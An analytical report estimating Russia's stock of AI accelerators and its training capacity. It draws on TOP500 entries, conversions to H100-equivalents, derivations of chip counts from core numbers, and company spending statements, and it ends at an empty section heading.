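# Estimating Russia's AI compute stock and training capacity

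## What an estimate of AI compute counts

AI compute means both the hardware that trains and runs AI models and the arithmetic it performs. Most of that arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built to do many simple calculations at once. Outside China, most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The number of accelerators a country has, and the number it can connect for one job, limit the size of the models it can train by itself. The main Russian developers of large models are the search company Yandex and the state-owned bank Sber. Russia makes no competitive accelerator of its own, and its government does not publish how many foreign ones are in the country, so analysts have to estimate the number from supercomputer rankings, company statements, trade records and the models that Russian firms release.

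Estimating Russia's AI compute became much harder in 2022. Until then, Russian buyers dealt directly with manufacturers. T-invariant's *"Sunny Peak" of Sparrow Hills* (2024) quotes Sergei Abramov, a prominent Russian supercomputer designer who used to settle prices and delivery dates with Intel vice-presidents. When a new chip had problems, the maker's engineers would spend days with his team. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced chips and computers to Russia, and Nvidia stopped its official dealings there. Chips still arrive through intermediaries in other countries, a trade known in Russia as grey imports. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips* (2026) described it as continuing in April 2026. Buyers who depend on this trade have good reason to keep quiet, since publicity can expose their suppliers.

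Moscow State University tried to keep quiet about its newest supercomputer, MSU-270. It paid about 2.8 billion roubles for the components, and the procurement papers list all of them under the brand SOLAR PEAK, which does not exist on the world market. The supplier was a Hong Kong company that sells on AliExpress. T-invariant found that the specifications of the cables, nodes and modules matched Nvidia products, and that those of the network switches matched Huawei's. The university never entered the machine in the TOP500, the world ranking of supercomputers. Other owners are more open. HSE University in Moscow lists Nvidia H100s and H200s on its computing cluster's public page, although both chips reached the market after direct sales to Russia had ended. A lack of public information about a machine is therefore only weak evidence that it does not exist, but estimators also cannot assume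 that every owner is as secretive as Moscow State University.

### Speed, precision and the H100-equivalent

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a machine's speed, while total FLOP measures the work that went into a job. A teraflops is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaflops is 10^15 and an exaflops is 10^18.

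A speed in FLOP/s is hard to interpret without knowing the precision, the number of bits used for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, because rounding errors build up over many steps. Neural networks tolerate less precise numbers, so developers train them with 16 bits or sometimes 8. Chips process numbers with fewer bits much faster. Nvidia rates its A100 at 19.5 teraFLOP/s with 64 bits and 312 teraFLOP/s with 16.

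Manufacturers also advertise a rating "with sparsity", which is double the rating without it. If a developer has set half of a network's weights to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip those multiplications, and Nvidia counts them as though the chip had done them. Training runs for large models generally don't use sparsity, so the relevant rating for them is the "dense" one, which assumes that the chip skips nothing.

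| Accelerator | Dense 16-bit (teraflops) | 16-bit with sparsity | 8-bit with sparsity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | none | none | 0.13 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 624 | 1,248 | 0.32 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 | 3,958 | 1 |

The V100's speed comes from Wccftech, and the ratings with sparsity come from Nvidia's datasheets. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), which describes a German university machine, gives the dense speeds of the two newer chips. The last column divides each dense speed by the H100's. This ratio, the H100-equivalent, lets an analyst add up different kinds of chips. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, defines the unit by 8-bit speeds instead, but the A100's value is still 0.32 because both it and the H100 run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

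Yandex's Chervonenkis, the fastest machine that Russia has entered in the TOP500, is a simple example. ICT.Moscow, a site that catalogues Moscow's technology projects, lists it with 1,592 A100s. At 312 teraflops each, these provide about 497 petaflops of dense 16-bit speed. Dividing by the H100's 989 teraflops gives 502 H100-equivalents. A mixed cluster requires converting each type of accelerator separately and adding the results. Kostenetskiy and colleagues (2026) describe HSE University's machine when it had 48 A100s and 116 V100s. The A100s come to about 15 H100-equivalents and the V100s to slightly less than 15, for a total of about 30.

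The same hardware can have very different speed ratings, depending on the numerical precision and whether sparsity is counted. Chervonenkis scored 21.53 petaflops on Linpack, the 64-bit test behind the TOP500. Its dense 16-bit speed is 23 times that, and its 16-bit rating with sparsity would be 993 petaflops, 46 times its Linpack score. Even material for specialists sometimes mixes these measures. In a price comparison for Russian research institutes, *A New Generation of Computing Equipment for Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Egorshev, 2025) lists the A100 at 78 teraflops for 16-bit work and the H100 at 1,671. The first number leaves out the A100's matrix units, the part of the chip that does the AI arithmetic, while the second is so high that it must include both the matrix units and sparsity. These figures imply that one H100 replaces 21 A100s, when the true ratio is about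 three.

H100-equivalents compare chips only by their rated speeds. This causes little error between two Nvidia chips that run the same software, but it matters more for the Chinese accelerators that the Russian bank VTB began installing in March 2026. An engineer who spoke to T-invariant thought it quite feasible to run finished models on such chips but significantly harder to create new models. A ratio of rated speeds does not reflect that difference.

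### What "400 AI petaflops" means

MSU-270 opened on 1 September 2023. Moscow State University reported its total performance as "400 AI petaflops" and its internal network speed as 200 gigabits per second. The university did not give the numerical precision, chip count or manufacturer. www1.ru (2023), a Russian technology news site drawing on the state agency TASS, described the unit as the highest speed on specialised AI tasks, which does not specify the precision. The rector, Viktor Sadovnichy, said the machine might be the second or third most powerful in the world.

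Tom's Hardware's *Russian 400 AI PetaFLOPS Supercomputer for AI Comes Online* reports that MSU-270 is said to have around 100 of the latest graphics accelerators. If so, each chip supplies 4 petaflops, which matches the H100's rating at 8 bits with sparsity. The final datasheet lists that rating as 3,958 teraflops, and an earlier version from Nvidia (2024) rounds it to 4,000. This would mean that MSU-270 holds about 100 H100s and that the university used their highest rating. At dense 16-bit speed, the same chips would deliver 99 petaflops, about a quarter of the announced figure. All of this is inference from matching numbers, and the university has confirmed none of it.

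The numbers also fit an older chip, the A100. Nvidia advertised its DGX A100, a server with eight A100s, as delivering "5 petaFLOPS AI", which is nearly the university's own phrase. A datasheet from Nvidia (2020) shows that this figure is for 16-bit calculations with sparsity. Eighty of these servers would deliver 400 petaflops by the same measure and contain 640 A100s, or about 200 H100-equivalents.

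Several details favour the A100s. A former university employee described the servers to T-invariant as a kind of clone of Nvidia's DGX. The government allotted the money in December 2021 and March 2022, before Nvidia had shipped any H100s. The network runs at half the speed of the one in a large H100 machine of the same year, discussed below. T-invariant converts the 2.8 billion roubles to between 25 and 28 million dollars, which is roughly 40,000 dollars a chip for 640 chips, including servers, storage and network, but at least 250,000 a chip for 100. An H100 sold for about 30,000 dollars at the time, so smugglers would have had to charge an extraordinary markup to explain the higher figure. However, the A100 reading contradicts the only reported chip count, unless someone mistook servers for chips. About 200 H100-equivalents seems the better estimate, with 100 as the low case.

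Either reading greatly weakens the rector's claim. In 2024 he compared MSU-270's 400 petaflops with the 5 petaflops of the university's older machine, Lomonosov-2, as if the two figures were comparable (www1.ru, 2024). The 5 is a theoretical 64-bit peak, which TOP500 lists as 4.95. At 64-bit precision, 100 H100s would peak at 6.7 petaflops and 640 A100s at 12.5, so MSU-270 is perhaps one and a half to two and a half times as fast as Lomonosov-2 for 64-bit work, rather than the eighty times the published figures suggest. Chervonenkis peaks at 29 petaflops on the same scale, and it ranked only 19th in the world in 2021.

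### Chips owned, chips working and models trained

Even a correct conversion gives only the amount of hardware. An estimate should distinguish four quantities. The installed stock is all the AI accelerators physically in Russia, running or not. The working stock is the part that is powered, intact and usable. Training capacity is the largest training run that one cluster of chips could complete in a set time. Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer used to train one model.

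Chervonenkis shows how far these can drift apart. Its installed stock is 1,592 A100s. TOP500 (2026) still lists it, in 101st place in June 2026, with the score it earned in 2021, but the ranking carries old results forward from one edition to the next, and a listing says nothing about how many of the chips still run. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tenth have failed. The working stock is then about 1,430. A training run never reaches the rated speed of its chips, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another, and the share it does reach, the utilisation, is commonly 30 to 45 per cent. At 40 per cent, a run of 90 days on all the working chips would come to

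1,430 × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is the training capacity, but Yandex also has services to run. If it used half the working chips to train a new model for 30 days, the model's training compute would be 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the capacity. An analyst who inferred the size of the cluster from the finished model alone would therefore greatly underestimate it. Starting from the chip count instead would lead the analyst to think Yandex had trained a far larger model than it had.

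Training capacity can also be lower than a chip count implies. In an ordinary training run, all the chips advance in step, so faster chips wait for slower ones. Adding HSE University's V100s to a run on its 48 A100s would therefore help little, and only half of the cluster's 30 H100-equivalents may count toward its training capacity. Manufacturers' support has also ended, and an engineer familiar with Nvidia's rules told T-invariant that a buyer without it loses 20 to 30 per cent of performance but still gets a working machine. That is one person's estimate, but such a loss would lower training capacity without changing the installed stock.

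Estimates of AI compute outside Russia are similarly uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, even though OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses. The interval has to be wider for owners that disclose less.

### Which machines count as Russian

A machine might count as Russian because it is in Russia, because Russians own it, or because Russians can use it. Chervonenkis meets all three criteria, but other machines meet only some of them, so the choice of criterion can change the total severalfold.

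Nebius is the hardest case for a test of ownership. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) recounts that Arkady Volozh, the founder of Yandex, set up this Netherlands-based cloud company, which has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power. TOP500's *ISEG* entry describes a Nebius machine of H100s, installed in 2023, with a 400-gigabit network and a Linpack score more than twice that of Chervonenkis. Its core count implies 1,520 H100s, three times Chervonenkis in H100-equivalents. When it entered the list in November 2023, Nebius still belonged to the Dutch holding company that owned Yandex's Russian business. The holding company sold that business in 2024 and took the name Nebius. A test of ownership would therefore have counted the cluster, which is larger than any that Russia has listed, as partly Russian before the sale and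 foreign after it, even though the hardware stayed where it was. The cluster never added to what a laboratory in Moscow could train at home. Kiselev thinks no company based in Russia could have won the Microsoft contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation wants Russian state agencies to have access to its clients' data.

Data centres in Siberia pose the opposite problem, because they are in Russia but may serve foreign customers. *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* (Aris, 2026) describes China as the biggest customer for computing in the region, which offers cheap hydropower and cold air. The evidence it gives is more modest than its title. Chinese carmakers in Russia have increased their spending on Russian cloud services thirteenfold, and Alibaba and Tencent are "reported to be exploring" Russian capacity. Much of the demand comes from a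 law that requires companies to store Russian users' personal data inside the country, which takes few accelerators. Aris gives no number of AI chips. If Chinese firms do place accelerators in Siberia, a count by location will include them. That is defensible, because the Russian state could requisition them or a Russian firm could rent them, but Russian developers would not have day-to-day use of them.

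Usability is the natural test for American firms, but it is nearly impossible to apply to Russia. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, so Epoch AI counts what a developer uses, regardless of who owns it. A Russian team that rents accelerators abroad, however, perhaps through a company registered in a third country, leaves no customs record, and the provider has strong reasons not to disclose its customer. The closest to a documented case is a plan that VTB was considering in 2025 for a centre in China where Russian and Chinese specialists could test AI devices without importing them. According to T-invariant, the plan concerned watches, household appliances and industrial assistants more than processors. Rented foreign compute may well matter for particular Russian models, but an estimate can only mention it as a possible addition of unknown size.

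An estimate also depends on which chips it includes. Russian companies use graphics cards made for games and workstations as well as data-centre accelerators. Kirpinsky's presentation for the Russian cloud provider Selectel lists Nvidia's consumer RTX 4090 for rent alongside the H100 and H200, and Egorshev's price comparison also includes desktop cards. Such cards can run trained models and train small ones, but they have less memory than data-centre chips, and the RTX 4090 lacks the fast direct links that let hundreds of A100s or H100s work as one machine. Gamers also own many of these cards, so including every capable card in the country would greatly inflate the estimated stock but add almost nothing to training capacity.

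Undisclosed state and military machines are Russian by any definition, but the count misses them. T-invariant cites a 2021 report that Modul, a research centre founded by two large organisations of the Russian arms industry, had the second most productive cluster of Nvidia DGX servers in the country. Purchases made before the sanctions have sometimes left traces like this one, but later purchases under invented brand names may leave none. Even MSU-270, which the university's rector announced to the press, is closed to most of the university's own scientists.

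The most workable definition of Russian compute is therefore data-centre accelerators located in Russia, whoever owns or uses them. It suits the evidence, because trade records and most company statements concern chips at a particular location, and it fits the question of what Russia could train if foreign suppliers cut it off completely. It excludes Nebius, rented capacity abroad and consumer cards. It includes any accelerators in Siberia that serve Chinese tenants, so it overstates what Russian developers can use, though probably only slightly so far. It also includes secret machines, but a total built from public sources will miss them and so tend to be too low, by an amount that can't be estimated from those sources.

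## The supercomputers Russia listed before 2022

The best-documented accelerators in Russia are in six supercomputers that Yandex, Sber and the telecoms company MTS had entered in the TOP500 by November 2021. The owners bought this hardware openly and wanted people to know about it, so the chip models and measured speeds are public. Together the six machines held about 4,700 A100s and 1,200 V100s, or roughly 1,640 H100-equivalents. Russia's total stock at the end of 2021 was at least this large.

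### How the TOP500 works

The TOP500 list has come out every June and November since 1993. It ranks computers by Rmax, the speed they reach on the 64-bit Linpack test, in which they solve a very large system of linear equations. It also gives Rpeak, the speed the hardware could reach in theory. Chervonenkis reached 73 per cent of its Rpeak. *An Approach to Analyzing the Entries of HPC Systems in Supercomputer Ratings* (Kuleshov and Nikitenko, 2026) quotes an average of 67 per cent from earlier research.

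Entry to the Top500 list is voluntary. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as the five hundred machines that "happened to submit" results. Some of the world's fastest computers have been missing from it. The Next Platform (2021) complained that China had run Linpack on two supercomputers that were missing from both the June and November lists that year. In June 2026 another Chinese machine, LineShine, entered the list in first place.

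By contrast, Russian companies publicized their supercomputers in 2021. Sber's cloud subsidiary rented out its computers and presented its new one, Christofari Neo, as the most powerful in Russia. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, it soon lost that title to Chervonenkis when the next TOP500 list came out. ICT.Moscow's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021) reported that the new entries had lifted Russia from 11th to 8th place among countries by total Linpack speed.

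### The six machines

| Machine | Owner | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Linpack (petaflops) | Rank, Nov 2021 | Rank, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100 (80 GB) | 502 | 21.53 | 19 | 107 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 A100 (80 GB) | 343 | 16.02 | 36 | 140 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 A100 (40 GB) | 346 | 12.81 | 40 | 172 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 792 A100 (80 GB), derived | 250 | 11.95 | 43 | 181 |
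| Christofari | Sber | 1,200 V100, derived | 152 | 6.67 | 72 | 273 |
| Grom | MTS | 160 A100 (40 GB), derived | 50 | 2.26 | 294 | off the list |
| **Total** | | **4,728 A100, 1,200 V100** | **1,643** | **71.24** | | |

The scores and 2021 ranks come from TOP500. The 2026 ranks and the number of chips in each Yandex machine come from *68th Edition of the Ranking of the Most Powerful Supercomputers Published* (2026) on OpenNET, a Russian site about open-source software. The table omits a seventh Russian entry from 2021, Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2. Its Nvidia K40M and P100 accelerators are older than the V100 and lack matrix units.

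Yandex owned almost three quarters of the total, split across three machines. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, and Galushkin was in the city of Vladimir. According to CNews, a Russian technology site, a source told Forbes that the three machines are independent. The largest group of listed chips that could work on a single training run was therefore Chervonenkis's 1,592 A100s, less than a third of the total in H100-equivalents.

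Nearly all of this hardware was new. Christofari entered the list in 29th place in late 2019, according to East-West Digital News' *Sberbank and SberCloud launch Russia's fastest supercomputer*. OpenNET counts only two Russian machines in the 2020 rankings. By November 2021, three months before direct purchases ended, the listed AI hardware was almost eleven times Christofari's 152 H100-equivalents.

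Linpack scores would be a poor guide to the number of chips. Galushkin has eight fewer A100s than Lyapunov but scored 25 per cent higher, probably partly because its chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, while Lyapunov's have 40. More memory allows a larger system of equations, which usually uses the chips more fully. It also lets a developer fit a model onto fewer chips during training. H100-equivalents do not account for memory, so the two machines look almost identical in the table.

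### Counting chips from the "cores" column

The TOP500 does not give the number of accelerators in a machine, and no exact count is available for the Sber and MTS machines. It does give a number of "cores", which for machines with Nvidia chips usually includes both the CPU cores and the GPUs' streaming multiprocessors, the identical blocks that make up each GPU. The list counts each streaming multiprocessor as one core. An A100 has 108 of them and a V100 has 80.

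Christofari Neo is made of DGX A100 servers, each with two 64-core processors and eight A100s. One server therefore counts as

2 × 64 + 8 × 108 = 992 cores.

The entry for Christofari Neo lists 98,208 cores. At 992 cores per server, that is exactly 99 servers, which hold 792 A100s. This agrees with the only figure Sber's cloud company published, "more than 700". Grom's TOP500 page lists 19,840 cores, or exactly 20 servers with 160 A100s.

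The older Christofari uses a different server, the DGX-2. *NVIDIA DGX-2*, documentation from IT4Innovations, a Czech supercomputing centre that owns one, lists 16 V100s and two Xeon 8168 processors per server. Each Xeon has 24 cores, so one server counts as 2 × 24 + 16 × 80 = 1,328 cores, and Christofari's 99,600 cores correspond to 75 servers with 1,200 V100s.

The divisions leave no remainder, which is a good sign because a wrong formula would almost always leave one. The formula for the DGX A100 also works for foreign machines made of the same servers. Nvidia's Cambridge-1 comes to exactly 80 servers and the University of Florida's HiPerGator AI, as listed in 2021, to exactly 140. Christofari Neo, Grom and Cambridge-1 also all have a theoretical speed (Rpeak) of about 151 teraflops per derived server, as they should if the counts are right.

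The derived figures for Yandex's machines can be checked against published chip counts. Galushkin's 134,912 cores give 136 servers, which matches the published number. The same calculation gives 195 servers for Chervonenkis, which has 199, and 132 for Lyapunov, which has 137. Yandex may have left a few servers out of the Linpack run or added them afterwards. Either way, the column seems to count only the hardware used in the run, so the derived figures for Sber and MTS could also be a few per cent too low.

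Much larger errors come from mixing up two meanings of "cores". Yandex's *Supercomputers* page gives Chervonenkis 25,472 cores, counting only processor cores (128 in each of 199 servers). Dividing that number by 992 would give fewer than 26 servers and about 200 A100s, an eighth of the real number. OpenNET wrongly describes the TOP500's 193,440 cores as AMD processor cores. Dividing that number by 128 would give about 1,500 servers and 12,000 A100s.

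A few owners also fill in the core-count column differently. In the June 2026 edition of the TOP500, the translation company DeepL and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb each have a machine built from DGX H100 servers, with nearly the same Rpeak of about 17 petaflops. Fastweb's entry has 36,208 cores, which is exactly 31 servers, but DeepL's has 20,480, which is not a whole number of servers. The method is reliable only when the core count gives a whole number of servers and the theoretical speed agrees, as is the case for the Sber and MTS machines.

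### Why 1,640 is a floor for the end of 2021

The total is unlikely to be too high. Every machine in it ran Linpack, and the three derived counts make up only 27 per cent of the H100-equivalents. Using the TOP500's implied server count for Yandex as well would remove 72 A100s, about 1.4 per cent of the total.

The TOP500 leaves out small clusters. Grom took 294th place with 160 A100s, so an institute with a few dozen could not have made the list. HSE University's cluster of A100s and V100s would have scored about 1.3 petaflops if its chips had matched the speed of those in the listed Russian machines. That is little more than half of Grom's result and probably too low for a place. The list also ranks only whole machines, so it excludes accelerators that a company spreads across ordinary data centres to run search or speech recognition, as well as single servers that a cloud provider rents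 out.

Other owners had machines large enough for the Top500 but preferred not to list them. The DGX cluster of Modul, the arms-industry research centre, is not among the seven Russian entries on the November 2021 list.

The sources do not show how much compute the unlisted machines added, but it was probably less than the listed total. One missing machine as large as Christofari Neo would raise that total by 15 per cent, so doubling it would take six or seven. Before the sanctions, a Russian company that bought on that scale usually announced it. Secret clusters and small ones could plausibly add some tens of per cent. A stock several times the listed one would require a great deal of hardware that owners did not announce, even though announcing it then carried no penalty.

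The six machines provided about 1.6 exaflops at dense 16-bit speed and 71 petaflops on Linpack, so Russia had passed one exaflop in 2021 only by the 16-bit measure.

### From 19th place to 107th

All the Russian AI machines have fallen steeply in the ranking. Christofari fell from 29th at its debut to 35th in June 2020, 61st in June 2021, 72nd in November 2021 and 273rd in November 2026, with the same score of 6.67 petaflops in all these editions. Galushkin's score also stayed the same as it fell from 36th in 2021 to 134th in June 2026 and 140th in November 2026.

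A machine's rank depends on everyone else's machines. Kuleshov and Nikitenko cite the computer scientist Dror Feitelson's finding from the 1990s that a machine's rank number doubles every year on average. At that rate Chervonenkis would have fallen to about 600th by November 2026, which is off the list. It was 107th, so its rank number has doubled only about every two years. Turnover has slowed across the whole list. The November edition had 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026), and Chervonenkis lost only six places in the preceding half-year.

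A supercomputer's rank can fall even when its owner buys much better AI hardware. HiPerGator AI ranked 30th in November 2021, with 1,120 A100s and a score of 17.20 petaflops. The University of Florida has since replaced that entry with one for about 500 of Nvidia's newer B200s. By Nvidia's ratings, this roughly tripled the machine's 16-bit speed, but its Linpack score rose only to 17.49 because Linpack uses 64-bit arithmetic, where the B200 improves far less on the A100. The machine ranked 125th in June 2026.

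A machine drops off the TOP500 when the list's minimum score rises above its own. *China Still Leads the TOP500 Ranking* (2026), from the Russian computing publisher Open Systems, gives the minimum for November 2026 as 2.857 petaflops. Grom scored 2.26 and Lomonosov-2 scored 2.48, and neither is still listed. OpenNET counts seven Russian entries from 2021 to 2024, six from November 2024 to June 2025, and five now. Grom had the lower score, so it must have dropped off first. Its removal lowers the listed total by 50 H100-equivalents but is not evidence that MTS has switched off or sold any chips.

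The November 2026 list still ranked all three Yandex machines using their 2021 scores. But in October, Yandex was moving them to new sites after drone attacks on its data centres and had given no date for restarting them.

No Russian AI machine has entered the TOP500 since November 2021, and all five that remain were already on it then. Lack of hardware does not explain this, because about 64 Nvidia H100s or H200s, which fit in eight servers, would have been enough for a place in November 2026. That estimate is based on Kazakhstan's AI-Farabium, which scored 17.93 petaflops, or about 45 teraflops per chip if it has the 400 H200s its core count implies. The H100 has the same arithmetic speed. MSU-270 should qualify easily whether it has 640 A100s or 100 H100s. With 640 A100s, it would resemble Cambridge-1, which ranked 194th in June 2026 with 9.68 petaflops. With 100 H100s, it would score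 about 4.5 petaflops.

Russian owners have evidently stopped submitting results. An entry names the chips and usually the network equipment, which a buyer of grey imports would want to hide. Owners in Kazakhstan don't have this reason for secrecy, and the country now has two machines on the list, Alem.Cloud in 110th place and AI-Farabium in 128th. Their core counts imply 864 H200s, equivalent to more than half the combined H100-equivalents of the five Russian machines still listed. This comparison covers only machines that the two countries have chosen to disclose, and it includes no Russian machines from after 2021.

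### The Russian Top50

Russia also has a national ranking, the Top50, which Moscow State University's Research Computing Center compiles. It began in 2004 and covers the most powerful computers in Russia and neighbouring former Soviet countries. Kuleshov and Nikitenko, who work at the centre, call it the most comprehensive source of data on Russian systems. It records what the machines are used for, which helps to separate AI clusters from those that forecast weather or simulate physics.

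The Top50 is useful for an estimate mainly because it includes smaller machines. Only seven Russian computers were fast enough for the TOP500 in November 2021 and chose to enter, whereas the Top50 lists fifty machines and can therefore include university and industrial clusters that the TOP500 omits. It also helps to date the growth of the stock. prog.world's *Updated TOP50 (rating of CIS supercomputers)* describes the edition in which Christofari first appeared, in first place with 6.7 petaflops. Lomonosov-2 was second with 2.5, so no other AI cluster faster than that had submitted a result. This supports the evidence from the TOP500 that Russia had one large AI machine before the purchases of 2021.

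The Top50 shares many of the TOP500's weaknesses, including its reliance on Linpack results and owners' submissions. Kuleshov and Nikitenko acknowledge that each edition records a machine as it was on the day of submission and leaves out its upgrade history. An owner could double the number of GPUs in a cluster, and the ranking would not show it until the next submission. Kuleshov and Nikitenko also cite Nikitenko's earlier finding that the standard descriptions in such rankings often read like marketing and lack detail about what is inside each server. They have built a tool that links each machine's Top50 record with its history in the TOP500 and other world rankings, but it works only with machines that someone has already reported.

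The Top50 is no help for the years that matter most. *Supercomputers of Russia* (2026), a post on the blog platform of the Russian security site SecurityLab, notes that the ranking's public archive ends with the March 2023 edition and includes neither the newer private clusters nor recent upgrades. The archive also lacks MSU-270, which opened in September 2023 at the university that compiles the ranking.

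## What Russian companies have said they own since 2022

No new Russian AI machine has entered the rankings since 2021, so evidence about later purchases has to come from the companies. A stated number of chips measures the stock directly, but few people have given one, and the two best-known numbers are not attributed to a named person. Spending figures put an upper limit on what a company could have bought, but they usually include salaries and many other expenses. Cloud catalogues, server makers' product lists and the hardware named in a model's documentation show that someone had access to a particular chip, but not how many they had.

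### The counts of 10,000 and 9,000

www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* reported in March 2025 that Russian data centres contained only about 10,000 graphics processors. The article names two managers: Dariy Khalitov, a vice-president of the telecoms company Rostelecom, and Alexey Kuznetsov, who directs new cloud products at MTS Web Services. However, it attributes to them only a forecast that Russia will need 70,000 by 2030. The 10,000 has no named speaker. It may come from the same managers, but the article does not explain who counted the chips, which models they included or whether "data centres" covers the private facilities of Sber and Yandex.

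The other number is for Sber alone, and comes from several news sites that reported in 2026 that the bank had obtained only 9,000 GPUs since the invasion. *Russia's AI Ambitions Stalled by Putin's Tech Distrust*, published by 112.ua, presents this as fact, credits the Ukrainian site TSN.ua and adds that the chips are for training neural networks. Khomenko, in *Putin's Tech Paranoia Is Dragging Russia Into the Past*, names an earlier source, the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL).

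The RFE/RL article, *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025), was published on 7 February 2025. It cites an anonymous AI expert with close ties to Sber's AI team, who put the total since February 2022 at "around 9,000". Dobrynin wrote that RFE/RL could not independently confirm the number, and he did not mention chip models or limit the count to training. By 2026 the figure was being repeated with "only" in place of "around", without the warning, and as if the count from early 2025 were current.

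The two claims, 9,000 accelerators for Sber and 10,000 for all of Russia, are hard to reconcile. The six machines that Russian companies listed in 2021 had about 5,900 accelerators. If Sber then obtained 9,000 more, Russia had at least 14,900 by early 2025, assuming that the old machines were still there and the new chips were in Russia. A national total of 10,000 would leave only about 4,100 for all buyers' purchases over three years. The 10,000 may cover only commercial data centres that rent out space or computing power, which is the business of both managers' companies. Sber's 9,000 may also include small cards, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

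Converting either claim to H100-equivalents requires an assumption about the chips. If the 10,000 includes the listed machines, the total is about 2,900 H100-equivalents if the other 4,100 chips are all A100s, and about 5,700 if they are all H100s. Adding Sber's reported 9,000 to the listed machines gives 4,500 if those 9,000 are all A100s, and 10,600 if they are all H100s. All of these totals would be lower if some of the chips were small cards.

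Sber has published one GPU count under its own name, on the recruiting page *Vacancies in AI*, which advertises a "1900 GPU large computing cluster". The page probably dates from 2023, since it gives the number of interns hired in 2022. The count almost certainly combines two older machines, Christofari and Christofari Neo. Christofari has 1,200 V100s, and Sber's cloud company said that Christofari Neo had "more than 700" A100s, for a total of about 1,900. Adding the recruiting page's number to the listed machines would therefore count the same chips twice.

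Yandex has apparently disclosed no newer cluster. In October 2026, Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) still described Chervonenkis as the most powerful of Russia's publicly disclosed supercomputers. One faint sign of newer hardware is that Yandex said in the summer of 2026 that it was adding liquid cooling to air-cooled data centres, partly to control the temperature of heavily loaded racks. Newer accelerators produce more heat than A100s, so this would fit a purchase of H100s or later chips, but it doesn't prove one. A national estimate therefore has to guess how much newer hardware, if any, Yandex, the country's largest listed owner, has.

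### From roubles to chips

Sber has been much more open about its AI spending. Its chief executive, Herman Gref, said in November 2025 that the bank had invested just over 100 billion roubles in AI in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, and planned to invest 350 billion in 2026 (Interfax, *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026*, 2025). He said that practically all of the 2026 money would go to generative AI, and mentioned the cost of developing, training and experimenting with models. He did not say how much would go on hardware.

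Converting the 2025 figure into chips requires an exchange rate, the share spent on accelerator servers and the price of a server. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) converts one rouble figure at about 84 to the dollar and others at about 91. The calculation below uses 84, which puts Sber's spending at $1.79 billion.

For the price, Mironenko, in *How Russia is losing the AI race*, gives 30,000 to 40,000 dollars for an advanced GPU, and notes that parallel imports cost more. Eight chips at 35,000 dollars come to 280,000. Suppose that the rest of the server and its share of the network cost 120,000, and that intermediaries add 25 per cent. An eight-chip server then costs 500,000 dollars. If 30 per cent of Sber's spending went on such servers, the result is

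150 × 10^9 roubles ÷ 84 × 0.30 ÷ 500,000 × 8 ≈ 8,600 chips.

The share, the markup and the cost of the rest of the server are all assumptions. The table varies each one separately and then all three together.

| Input changed | Cautious value | Generous value | Chips bought in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate (roubles per dollar) | 91 | 76 | 7,900 to 9,500 |
| Price of an eight-chip server | $660,000 | $360,000 | 6,500 to 11,900 |
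| Share spent on accelerator servers | 10% | 60% | 2,900 to 17,100 |
| All three | | | 2,000 to 26,000 |

The estimate depends most on the share of Sber's AI spending that goes to compute, which Sber has not published, and hardly at all on the exchange rate. AI spending can also include staff. CNews' *Sberbank Triples Hiring in AI-Related Fields* (2026) reports that the bank hired almost three times as many AI specialists in the first nine months of 2026 as in its comparison year.

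The anonymous count of 9,000 chips allows a rough check on the share of Sber's AI budget spent on accelerators. Sber reportedly acquired the chips over three years. At 500,000 dollars a server, they would cost about 47 billion roubles in total, or an average of about 16 billion a year, which is 16 per cent of what Sber spent on AI in 2024. If the same share went on accelerators in 2025, Sber added about 4,500 chips that year. This is probably a better estimate than 8,600, although it depends on that unconfirmed count.

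Denis Filippov, who heads MTS's AI company, predicted that Russian sales of AI to businesses and government would reach 170 billion roubles in 2025, with hardware making up 70 per cent, bne IntelliNews reported. This hardware probably includes ordinary servers, storage, networks and smaller cards. If all 119 billion roubles were spent on H100 servers at the price above, they would contain almost 23,000 chips, more than twice the 10,000 that www1.ru gave for the whole country in March 2025. The AI market is also loosely defined. The bne IntelliNews article quotes another estimate of 1.9 trillion roubles for the "broader" AI market in 2024.

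Planned spending is even weaker evidence. At 76 roubles to the dollar and with the other middle assumptions, Sber's 350 billion roubles for 2026 would buy about 22,000 chips, if intermediaries could find that many. Sber also spent 32.4 billion roubles of its technology money between January and July 2026 on almost half of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer. Tom's Hardware reported the main purchase, and CNews' *Sberbank Spent 5.4 Billion on Shares in a Russian Microelectronics Giant* (2026) reported a later one. Element makes chips for defence and industry, so the purchases added no AI accelerators, whether or not Sber counts them as AI investment.

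### Catalogues, product lists and model documentation

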